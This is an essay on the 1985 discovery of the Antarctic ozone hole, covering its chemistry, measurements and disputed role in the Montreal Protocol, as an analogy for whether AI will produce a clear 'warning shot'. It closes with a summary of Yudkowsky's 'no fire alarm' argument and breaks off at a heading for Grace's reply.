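# The 1985 Antarctic ozone hole discovery as a warning shot for AI

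## What was known before 1985 and what the Antarctic measurements showed

The Antarctic ozone hole is a severe thinning of the ozone layer that appears over Antarctica each southern spring. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported it in *Nature* on 16 May 1985. They suspected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the cause. These stable industrial chemicals were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited CFCs. Later amendments required countries to phase them out.

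Writers on artificial intelligence cite this sequence when they ask whether a visible shock could bring governments to agree on limits for AI. The argument from ozone to AI has four premises:

- The discovery of 1985 was a clear signal of danger.
- That signal produced the treaty.
- AI will give a comparable signal while there is still time to act.
- Governments would respond to it as they responded to the ozone hole.

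Such a signal is usually called a "warning shot", a term with two senses. In the broad sense, a warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and policymakers, whether or not it does any harm. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, quotes a strict definition of a warning shot as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk" by making people worry about worse catastrophes. (Existential risk is danger to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.) The catalogue uses "warning sign" for the broad sense but notes that many writers treat the two terms as synonyms.

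The ozone hole qualifies as a warning shot only in the broad sense. It opened over a continent with almost no inhabitants, and nobody in 1985 could identify anyone it had harmed. AI Impacts grades its harm as significant for the region, but bases that grade on a projection of how many skin cancers a 10% loss of ozone would cause, not on a count of actual cases.

### Chlorine and the ozone layer

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 50 km above the ground, where sunlight makes it by splitting ordinary oxygen. It absorbs ultraviolet light with wavelengths below 320 nanometres that no other gas in the air absorbs (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, *The Antarctic ozone hole*, 2014). Without ozone, that light would reach the ground and damage DNA. In people, more exposure means more skin cancer and cataracts.

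CFCs are a threat because they last so long. James Lovelock and colleagues found in 1971 that the atmosphere still held almost all of the two commonest kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, that industry had ever made. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would become of them. Slow currents over the tropics lift the molecules above about 24 km, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

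Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In each cycle, a chlorine atom turns one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and can then start again, so even a few parts per billion of chlorine can matter. Two things slow the cycle. Its second reaction needs loose oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere, and most of the chlorine is in "reservoir" compounds (hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate) that do not attack ozone. Chemists therefore expected modest losses at an altitude of about 40 km.

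Some governments acted on this prediction before anyone had measured a loss, and the first bans came within a few years of 1974 (Ars Technica, *Ozone loss was a thing even before CFCs were widely used*, 2026). Sweden moved to ban most aerosol sprays in January 1978, and the United States barred CFC propellants from nearly all spray cans the same year. Manufacturers went on making CFCs for refrigeration, air conditioning, foam and solvents, so the history page *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* overstates the American measure when it describes it as a ban on CFC production.

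The forecasts then became less alarming. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences evaluation put the global ozone loss at 5–9% over a hundred years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. By 1985 the losses predicted by models were moving towards zero, according to *Ozone hole 25 years* (2010), a climate blog post, and few people expected much from the treaty diplomats were about to conclude.

That treaty was the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. Kuthunur (2025), in *How the World Mobilized to Shrink the Hole in the Ozone Layer*, counts 28 signatories, including most of the CFC-producing countries. They agreed to cooperate and do research but accepted no binding limits on CFCs. Farman's team had sent the Antarctic paper to *Nature* in December 1984, but the journal did not publish it until eight weeks after the signing. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention as a result of the discovery,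 which seems unlikely given these dates.

Before the ozone hole was discovered, a theory had identified the right chemicals, some countries had imposed restrictions, and governments had agreed on a framework treaty. But in March 1985 governments still had no published measurement of serious ozone loss.

### The record from Halley

The measurements came from Halley, a British station on the Antarctic coast at 76° south. Observers there used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares ultraviolet light at a wavelength that ozone absorbs strongly with light at one it absorbs weakly. The fainter the first is relative to the second, the more ozone lies overhead. The results are given in Dobson units (DU), where 100 DU equals a layer of pure ozone 1 mm thick at surface pressure and 0°C. The monthly values in *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* (Shanklin, 2017)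 start in August 1956. The observing season ran from the end of August to mid-April, with the most reliable readings from 6 September, so it covered the whole southern spring.

Nobody at the Survey was looking for a spring decline. Shanklin joined in 1977, and one of his jobs was to work through a backlog of handwritten readings. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British research funder UKRI, he prepared a display for an open day in Cambridge when newspapers were reporting that spray cans and exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely and compared recent values with older ones to show that nothing had changed, but the recent spring values looked lower. He continued through the backlog to check whether this was a single odd year, and found that spring values had been declining since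 the late 1970s.

In earlier decades, spring ozone values at Halley were around 300 DU. By 1983 the monthly mean had fallen below 200 DU, according to a University of Reading account, and by 1984 the ozone layer over the station was about two-thirds of its earlier thickness. The team could call this a trend because it had 28 years of readings. *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* reproduces the captions of the paper's graphs. One graph compared the 1980–84 average with the mean and extremes of 16 earlier seasons. Another made the same comparison for the Argentine Islands, a second British station further north, where the change was much smaller. A third plotted the October means from 1957 to 1984 alongside the amounts of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in Southern Hemisphere air.

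In that last graph the CFC scale ran downwards, so that rising concentrations followed the falling ozone. The graph was dramatic but weak evidence of cause, since anything that had risen steadily over the same years would have fitted about as well. The better argument was by elimination. The station's upper-air records showed no matching change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, so Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) concluded in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that "possible chemical causes must be considered". They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine, through chlorine's effect on the balance between two nitrogen oxides. They were right about the chlorine and the cold, but the reactions turned out to be different from the ones they proposed.

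The paper also criticized a forecasting method. The reassuring predictions came from one-dimensional models, which each described the atmosphere as a single vertical column at 30° north. Farman and colleagues complained that people often accepted the results "by default as global estimates", even though a column at that latitude leaves out the polar night and the cold that goes with it.

Douglass and colleagues call the depletion unexpected in its size, date, location and season. It also occurred in the lower stratosphere, where no study had predicted that extra chlorine would have much effect. The 1985 signal was therefore not entirely clear. The fall in ozone was far outside anything in the Halley record, and nobody who trusted the instrument could take it for noise. But it did not match what CFC theory had predicted, so a scientist could accept every reading and still doubt that CFCs were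 to blame.

### What the satellites had recorded

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole globe since late 1978, yet a small British team with a ground instrument published first. The popular explanation is that NASA's software discarded the low readings as errors, and that the agency found the hole only when it went back to the data after the British paper. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, repeats this account in his history of the treaty. The climate scientist Gavin (2017) also repeated it for years before testing it in a RealClimate blog post, *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

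The software flagged any value below 180 DU as suspect but did not delete it. The threshold was sensible, because no one had recorded a value below 200 DU before 1983 and the instrument was not calibrated for such thin ozone. In the summer of 1984, NASA's ozone team processed the data for October 1983 and noticed a jump in the number of flags. They first suspected a faulty sensor, so they checked the data against the only Antarctic ground readings publicly available at the time, which came from the South Pole and showed a healthy level of about 300 DU. Those readings were wrong because the station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, a mistake they did not report until 1986.

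The satellite's values for the rest of the world looked normal, so the low values remained unexplained. The team mapped them in 1984 and by December trusted them enough to submit an abstract for a conference in Prague in August 1985. The Halley paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

Much of this account comes from NASA scientists, who had reason to prefer it to the popular one. Farman's account was less favourable to NASA. In an oral-history interview that a reader quotes under Gavin's post, he said that something like 70% of the October data was flagged and that no one was looking at the flags. He thought NASA became aware of the problem around January 1985. The abstract is the best evidence of when NASA knew, because it was written at the time, and it dates from slightly before January 1985. The main claim in the story of the careless computer is wrong. Gavin instead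 blames "poor communications and siloed researchers", and Shanklin's experience supports this. He had written to the American centre that collected his station's readings to ask whether the satellites confirmed the low values, and nobody answered.

Others also had some of the evidence. Shigeru Chubachi measured very low ozone at the Japanese station Syowa in the spring of 1982 and presented the results on a poster at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to another reader's comment on the same post, people at the conference told him to go home and check his calibration. Kleespies recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* that in 1978 he plotted the places where a satellite ozone program failed to give a usable answer and found most of them over the Antarctic. He says senior colleagues discussed the map for most of an hour without settling what it meant. The failures may not have been caused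 by low ozone, since unreasonably low ozone was only one of eight ways the program could fail, and the really low values came five years later.

Gavin thinks that someone else would soon have reported the hole if Farman's team had not, because so many people had data. That seems likely. It also means that for well over a year after October 1983, several groups had part of the signal and no one warned the public.

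*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to show that today's satellites could have detected human-caused ozone loss as early as 1957 if they had been operating since 1950. The researchers ran 16 versions of the atmosphere's history, including natural influences such as volcanic eruptions and El Niño, to find out how much ozone varies on its own. They then looked for the first year in which human-caused loss stood out from that variation. This happened first in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where the loss was smaller than at higher latitudes but the natural variation was smaller still. The main cause of the loss was carbon tetrachloride, a dry-cleaning and degreasing solvent, rather than CFCs. MIT News' *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole* reports that traces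 of the solvent in polar ice were already increasing by the 1940s.

The University of Bremen's *Ozone-Depleting CFCs Were Detected in the Air in Archived Measurements from 1951* (2026) reports that researchers found CFCs in old data from a Swiss mountain station, recorded 20 years before what had been the earliest known detection.

Neither finding describes a warning shot that people missed. No instrument of 1957 could have detected the tropical loss, and a slight thinning high above the equator that showed up only in statistics would have alarmed very few people outside the field. The Antarctic loss came later, in a place where ozone levels vary much more, but it was large enough to see on a map.

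The name comes from that map. In November 1985, the *New York Times* published NASA's picture of October 1983 in the article that first used the word "hole" in print. According to Gavin, Rowland had coined the term some months before. Farman thought it came from a NASA press release but was never sure who was responsible. NOAA, the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, traces it to satellite images in which very low ozone values encircled the continent for weeks. More than half of the ozone was still there, so "hole" was a metaphor.

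NASA's full analysis followed in August 1986, after the team recalibrated for thin ozone. Between 1979 and 1985, the lowest October value over the Antarctic had fallen by 40%, and ozone in the ring of high values around the hole had fallen by 20%. The satellite values for October 1983 agreed with Halley's. Two independent kinds of instrument now showed the same loss, over a region the size of a continent.

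### The dispute over the cause

Scientists agreed on the measurements but not on what had caused the loss, and between 1985 and 1987 they proposed three kinds of explanation. Some atmospheric scientists blamed air movements, arguing that if air from below had begun to rise into the polar stratosphere in spring, it would have brought little ozone with it and displaced air that held more. Others blamed the solar cycle, arguing that a peak in solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. Some chemists blamed chlorine, but the known cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone needs free oxygen atoms, and the lower stratosphere over Antarctica has hardly any when the sun is so low.

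Farman and Shanklin thought their data had already ruled out the rival explanations. Farman pointed to five years of falling ozone with no shift in winds or temperatures. Shanklin objected to the solar theory because the Halley record covered more than one solar cycle and showed no earlier dip of the kind. He added in a comment on Gavin's post that the satellite researchers used data going back only to 1976, which was too short a run to rule out the sun. These were good arguments for excluding other causes, but neither explained how chlorine could destroy so much ozone where the textbook reaction barely ran.

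Susan Solomon and colleagues supplied the missing step in 1986. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, seals off the air over the continent, and at 20 km the temperature stays below −80°C from mid-May to mid-October. Thin clouds form even in that very dry air. On the surface of the cloud particles the two reservoir compounds react with each other and release chlorine gas, which collects through the dark months. When the sun returns it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, and these destroy ozone by a different route, which Douglass and colleagues set out:

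Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

This cycle needs no free oxygen atoms, and visible light is enough to drive its last step. A related cycle with bromine adds to the damage. The main man-made sources of bromine are methyl bromide and the halons, which are used mainly in fire extinguishers. Starting in late August, the two cycles together remove 1–2% of the ozone each day. The hole is worst over Antarctica because these reactions need extreme cold. They also need sunlight after a long night, so the hole begins to form in spring.

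The chlorine theory also predicted that the air inside the vortex would hold a lot of reactive chlorine and very little reactive nitrogen, whereas the solar theory required a lot of reactive nitrogen. Solomon led expeditions to Antarctica in 1986 and 1987 and, according to MIT News, measured more chlorine dioxide than expected, a sign of active chlorine in the same air that was losing ozone.

In August and September 1987, NASA tested the chlorine explanation by flying research planes from southern Chile into the vortex to sample the air directly. Ozone dropped where chlorine monoxide (the ClO of the equations) rose sharply. Gavin calls the campaign's evidence definitive, and in 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, endorsed the chlorine explanation.

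UKRI writes that researchers "quickly agreed" that CFCs were responsible. Agreement took about two years, which is quick for atmospheric science, but delegates signed the Montreal Protocol before then, on 16 September 1987, while the campaign's planes were still flying. NASA released the campaign's first results two weeks later.

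## How much the discovery contributed to the Montreal Protocol

The argument from ozone to AI assumes that the discovery of the ozone hole produced the Montreal Protocol. This assumption tends to conflate three claims about the discovery's effects. There is good evidence that the discovery later led governments to strengthen the treaty's terms, mixed evidence that it brought the treaty about sooner, and very little evidence that it influenced the terms agreed in 1987.

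The dates in the table come mainly from three histories. Rowlands's doctoral thesis, *International Regime Formation*, draws on interviews with officials and covers events to the end of 1991. Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019) follows the dispute inside the Reagan administration. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* examines what the companies did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
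| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention and ask the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to restart talks on binding limits, with 1987 as the target |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley measurements |
| 1986 | The World Meteorological Organization publishes the international assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* |
| May 1986 | A UNEP workshop in Rome ends in disagreement |
| September 1986 | A second workshop, in Virginia, turns to a cap on total emissions; the main US industry alliance accepts a global limit |
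| November 1986 | The United States proposes a freeze followed by deep cuts |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which halves CFC use by 1999 |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports; the chemical company DuPont endorses a full phase-out |
| March 1989 | The European Community and the United States back a phase-out by 2000 |
| May 1989 | Eighty countries endorse the same goal in a non-binding declaration at Helsinki |
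| June 1990 | Parties meeting in London turn the 50% cut into a phase-out and add more chemicals |

### Whether the discovery hastened the treaty

In the popular account, the discovery helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from a sustainable-development institute, describes governments as "spurred on by the discovery" when they agreed to limits two years later. Its evidence is mostly the order of events, and it gets part of that order wrong by listing the American ban on CFCs in most spray cans as a response to the ozone hole. The ban came seven years before the discovery. Goodman and Bogart's *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a Georgetown University teaching case, makes the narrower claim that the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with interest groups at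 home and abroad.

The timetable is the best argument against the popular account. Two months before the Halley paper appeared, governments had already set 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. The two workshops of 1986 were also part of the Vienna plan, and the negotiators met the 1987 target.

The news from Antarctica did not change positions quickly either. According to Rowlands, industry representatives were sceptical at first because earlier findings had so often contradicted one another. The Rome workshop, held a year after the discovery, was in one journalist's words "a grave disappointment, characterised by bad temper and disagreement". Each side offered what would cost its own companies least. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, a use they had already given up at home, while the twelve countries of the European Community (EC) would discuss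 only a cap on production.

The target date did not guarantee a treaty. Governments had already failed to agree on a protocol in time for Vienna, partly because they doubted the science. Their positions shifted between the failure in Rome and the signing in Montreal sixteen months later, and participants disagree about whether the ozone hole had much to do with it.

Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, played down the discovery's influence in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He said that most scientists at the time found the hole alarming but regarded it as an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. He described the treaty as "preventive action on a global scale" against a danger that scientists had not yet proved. But Robert Reinstein, the alternate chief negotiator at Montreal, called the discovery "one of the big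 events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history from ADST, an association that records American diplomats' recollections.

Benedick had reasons to prefer his version. A diplomat gains from a story that credits mainly foresight and diplomacy, and in 2005 he was also drawing lessons for climate change, where opponents of limits were asking for more proof. But he was already telling the story in January 1988, when he published a newspaper article entitled "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster". His account of scientific opinion also fits the fact that the cause of the hole was still in dispute when delegates signed.

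Reinstein had no obvious stake in the question, but his recollection is vague. He named no decision that the discovery changed, and he attended his first negotiating session only in April 1987. His memory for dates was also poor, and he thought the Montreal cuts were due by 1992. He attributed the Nordic countries' zeal partly to the greater loss of ozone near the poles, but Norway, Sweden and Finland were already pressing for limits in 1983, two years before the discovery. They did so with Canada and Switzerland as the "Toronto Group", which the United States joined later that year.

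The two recollections are compatible, because an event can puzzle scientists and still alarm politicians. Militello goes further than Benedick's testimony and calls the discovery's effect on the negotiations "negligible", citing Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* and Benedick's own history, *Ozone Diplomacy*. The claim therefore rests at least partly on Benedick's word and should not count as a second, independent account. Militello's article also wrongly says that Farman's team proved the CFC theory in 1985, which, if true, would make a negligible effect much harder to believe.

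Better evidence comes from a statement made at the time by an opponent that changed sides. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of about 500 American producers and users, had lobbied against regulation since 1980. On 16 September 1986 its chairman, Richard Barnett, announced that it would support a "reasonable global limit" on the growth of CFCs. He cited NASA's recent estimates of ozone loss and the still unexplained ozone hole over Antarctica.

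But companies prefer to say that science persuaded them, and Rowlands describes several other pressures on them in 1986. A draft study by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicted many more skin cancers if emissions kept growing, and executives began to wonder whether victims might sue, as smokers were suing cigarette makers. The companies also worried about their public image. Above all, the EPA was under a court order to regulate CFCs after an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, took legal action. American firms could therefore expect limits at home whatever other countries did, and they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

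The legal pressure on the EPA did not depend on the ozone hole. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the agency act before the science was settled. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) credits a petition drafted by the lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the EPA to produce a plan for the ozone layer. Miller advised on the paper, so its account is not disinterested, but the court order gives it some support.

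Business strategy offers a further explanation. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, broke with other manufacturers in 1986 by supporting an international cap. According to Falkner, many observers thought DuPont was betting that it could develop substitutes before its rivals. Some European manufacturers suspected that the Americans had already developed them in secret. Benedick rejected this, pointing out that DuPont had stopped its research in 1981. The company resumed it only in 1986, so a head start cannot fully explain its support for a cap, though it may well have expected to develop substitutes first.

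Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, emphasizes people rather than markets. He concluded from more than 35 interviews that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, affected the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members gathered evidence, advised governments and companies, and gained influence over official decisions. They mattered most by changing the positions of the United States and DuPont, which changed the choices open to everyone else.

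The network's largest product before Montreal was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year, and it filled three volumes. NASA and its partners had launched the project in 1984, before anyone had published the Antarctic losses. It is the last assessment before the Montreal Protocol in NOAA's list of treaty steps and scientific assessments. Militello says it influenced the alliance's platform, which makes it another alternative to the ozone hole as an explanation for what happened in September 1986.

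The assessment did not settle whether the global ozone layer was already thinning. Rowlands takes it as a sign of broad agreement that damage had occurred. But Benedick, who also cites it, says thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. By 1987, scientists could agree mainly that continued growth in emissions would be dangerous.

Trade probably influenced Europe's position more than the ozone hole did. In February 1987 the Americans threatened trade sanctions if there was no agreement. The talks had also moved from banning particular uses of CFCs to cutting the total, which suited the EC because it could make the cuts in aerosol sprays, where substitutes were cheap. In 1988, aerosol sprays still accounted for 45% of the CFCs used in Europe, against 4% in the United States. Britain softened its position only after Imperial Chemical Industries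 (ICI), its largest producer, did. A British official told Rowlands that the growing scientific consensus had also made the EC more receptive, but that consensus covered much more than the ozone hole.

The discovery probably helped keep the talks on schedule. It gave the alliance a public reason to change its position, and it gave television a picture that anyone could understand. But the court order, the trade threat and the prospect of a market in substitutes also favored an agreement during the same months, and no source separates their effects from the discovery's.

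### What determined the terms of 1987

The treaty controlled five CFCs and three halons. For CFCs, it required a freeze in 1990, a 20% cut in 1994 and a 50% cut by 1999, all measured from 1986 levels, according to *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a reader's summary of a chapter by the policy scholar Edward Parson. Developing countries received a ten-year grace period, provided their use per person stayed low. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

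The 50% figure came out of a negotiation about technology and politics. In November 1986 the State Department had proposed a short-term freeze, then stepwise reductions to eventually eliminate most uses, with regular reviews of the science. Its illustrative steps went well beyond 50%. By the summer of 1987 many countries accepted a 20% cut, and the dispute was about a further 30%, which the Toronto Group wanted and the EC, Japan, the Soviet Union and several American agencies resisted.

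Within the Reagan administration, the EPA and the State Department argued that companies could manage a 20% cut through recycling and conservation, and that only the extra 30% would make them develop substitutes. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel wanted to delay controls until scientists agreed on what was happening, and objected that too few countries would join. A cost-benefit analysis by the president's economic advisers strengthened the case for the treaty, and Secretary of State George Shultz also argued for it. Reagan sided with Shultz. Militello attributes Reagan's decision to the State Department's arguments about American credibility, the support in Congress and the approaching 1988 election.

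Negotiators also disagreed about what the treaty should limit. The EC wanted to limit only production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption, which they defined as production plus imports minus exports. About 40% of European output went abroad, so under a production limit European firms could have supplied their home market by cutting exports, leaving their foreign customers short. Reinstein told ADST that he and a friend from the European Commission agreed over dinner and too much beer that the treaty should limit both. Neither had permission to propose this compromise, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so. Reinstein's account makes him look good, but the Protocol did limit both production and consumption.

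None of these bargains drew on measurements from Antarctica, and the models the negotiators relied on did not include the ozone hole. In April 1987 UNEP gathered atmospheric modellers at Würzburg in West Germany to compare their forecasts under different controls, and they agreed that continued emissions could cause significant ozone losses. But as NASA's Robert Watson pointed out in 1989, the models behind the Montreal limits left out the reactions on cloud particles that make the hole possible.

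The discovery could still have influenced the negotiations indirectly. According to a review, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, Karen Litfin's 1994 study of the negotiations argues that power and knowledge shaped each other, and that the framing and interpretation of evidence were central. The publisher's description of her book, *Ozone Discourses*, credits a small group of experts with persuading policymakers to think across generations. On that view, an unexplained loss of ozone could make caution seem reasonable even if it appeared in no calculation. Barnett's remark about the Antarctic mystery fits this account. The account plausibly describes the mood in which delegates bargained, but it does not explain why they settled on a 50% cut rather than 20% or 95%.

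### The move to a full phase-out

The evidence of influence is much more direct after Montreal. The Ozone Trends Panel had begun work in October 1986, after a NASA scientist told Congress that ozone was falling worldwide at an inexplicable rate. The panel included more than 100 scientists from ten countries. Watson, one of its leaders, recruited widely so that governments would find the results hard to dismiss, and the manufacturers' association also took part.

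On 15 March 1988 the panel announced that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic losses. It also reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986. The models behind the treaty had not predicted either loss, so they were probably underestimating future losses as well.

The ozone hole also gave governments a new target for the treaty. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about two with no visible effect on ozone before the spring losses began. By 1988 the level was about three parts per billion and rising. Holding it there would have made the hole permanent. To let the ozone layer recover, governments had to bring chlorine back down to two parts per billion or less, and a 50% cut in emissions could not do that because the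 chemicals stay in the air for decades. In October 1988 scientists at UNEP meetings in The Hague concluded that the hole would remain unless countries cut emissions of the controlled CFCs by at least 85% and also dealt with other chemicals such as methyl chloroform.

Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, gives a similar account. Two "disturbing claims" dated from 1985, one about extreme seasonal loss in Antarctica and one about large losses worldwide. Scientists reached an initial resolution of both in the year after the Protocol, which led to "spreading calls to completely eliminate" the chemicals. Parson gives the ozone hole a large share of the credit, but not all, since the worldwide losses were a separate finding.

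Falkner disputes how much credit the science deserves. Shortly after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it supported a complete end to CFC production, and its managers later said the evidence had persuaded them. Falkner replies that the report was inconclusive and recommended no particular policy, and that most companies using CFCs kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise. In his view, DuPont saw where the science was heading and moved early so it could help design an orderly phase-out. It spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor.

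Falkner understates the evidence on the Antarctic losses, which research flights in 1987 had tied closely to chlorine. But he is right that no scientific finding could oblige a company to give up a product. The panel's report best explains why DuPont acted in March 1988, and the company's lead in research helps explain why it acted before anyone else.

European companies and governments followed within a year. The German producer Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover, which no longer justified the bad publicity. In Britain, Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of aerosols containing CFCs. In the winter of 1988–89, an Arctic expedition found no ozone hole but did find air "primed for destruction". Ozone losses there would have exposed the populated north to more ultraviolet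 radiation, and two writers whom Rowlands cites credit this news with changing the EC's position. The EC backed a phase-out in March 1989, and President Bush did the same a day later, on condition that safe substitutes were available.

New technology made the goal easier to accept. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113. In 1988 AT&T and a partner announced a naturally derived alternative, and other firms found ways to skip the cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. By the time ministers met in London, the largest producers had already committed to a phase-out. Rowlands, who attended the meeting, still thought that growing scientific concern had helped push governments towards the faster timetable.

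### What would have happened without it

Others also had the Antarctic data, so little would have changed if only Farman's paper had been missing. It is harder to judge what would have happened if chlorine had destroyed ozone only slowly and no hole had opened.

A world without the discovery would still have had the Vienna timetable, the Toronto Group, the American court order and the threat of trade sanctions. It would also have had the reassuring forecasts of the early 1980s, which had already reduced political interest. At the end of 1986, some governments would accept nothing beyond a freeze on the two most common CFCs. So a weaker treaty in about 1987, or one similar to the Montreal Protocol some years later, seems more likely than no treaty. Peter Usher, a UNEP official, suggested to Rowlands that without the ozone hole, environmental groups might have had to play a larger part.

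The discovery mattered more to the later strengthening of the Protocol than to the original agreement. Without it, northern ozone losses would still have caused concern, but the case for returning chlorine to two parts per billion was based on the Antarctic hole. It is hard to imagine countries agreeing to a phase-out as early as 1990 without that case.

These are guesses, and the evidence supports little more. Rowlands compared ozone with global warming, on which governments had reached no comparable agreement by the end of 1991. But the two problems differed in cost as well as visibility. He also warned that his method could show that influences grew alongside the agreement, but not that they caused it.

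## Whether AI will produce an alarm that everyone recognises

The argument from ozone also assumes that AI will give a clear signal of danger while there is still time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected this assumption in his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (MIRI, *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky's historical examples were the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor. He did not mention the ozone hole, and other writers later made that link.

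### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out questionnaires in a room, then let smoke in. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who stayed calm. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three real participants. Someone reported the smoke in three of these groups (38%), but in the other five nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one person would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

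Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each person hides their worry, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He points out that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. People still respond more readily to the alarm, so he thinks embarrassment holds them back more than doubt about the fire.

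Eight groups is a small sample, but later research supports the general finding. Barleben and O’Mahony’s *Bystander Effect* describes a 1981 review of 56 comparisons, in 48 of which people helped more often when alone than in groups. That research is about helping others, which is not quite the same as escaping danger. The effect also depends on who the other bystanders are. In one later study, women said they would be more likely to step in against an attacker if the other bystanders were women.

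The finding is better established than the explanation that people feared embarrassment. Participants who stayed in the room said they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had not paid much attention to the others. They may have been protecting their pride, or the others' calm may have changed what they thought they saw.

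### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm for AI

Yudkowsky thinks people who say it is too early to work on AI safety are counting on some future event to show everyone when to start. He doubts that any event could do this, partly because even inventors can fail to foresee their own breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Everyone else knows less than the leading team, whose knowledge determines when the breakthrough happens.

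AI researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor guide, because tools improve fast. By his estimate, one computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He expects work at the best laboratories to feel hard until AGI arrives, because they pay people to do hard things.

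Yudkowsky suspects that most confident forecasts have no model behind them. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of researchers who had presented at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked the same about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

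People can always reinterpret a milestone after AI reaches it. Some had expected a computer to need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. So every sign will be open to argument, and a person who finds one convincing still won't know whether others do. Yudkowsky concludes that no sign short of a working AGI will make it common knowledge that the time to act has come. His advice, which MIRI quotes, is that people can either act without that common knowledge or not act.

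He offers a test for anyone who finds the evidence too uncertain. They can imagine a world where everyone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would feel much easier in that world, then other people's opinions were the obstacle, because the probability is the same in both worlds.

The argument is strong against waiting for agreement on dates but weaker as a general claim about warnings, because people can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on when the worst will happen. The ozone hole, for example, was a sign of damage but did not indicate when the worst would happen.

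### Grace's reply

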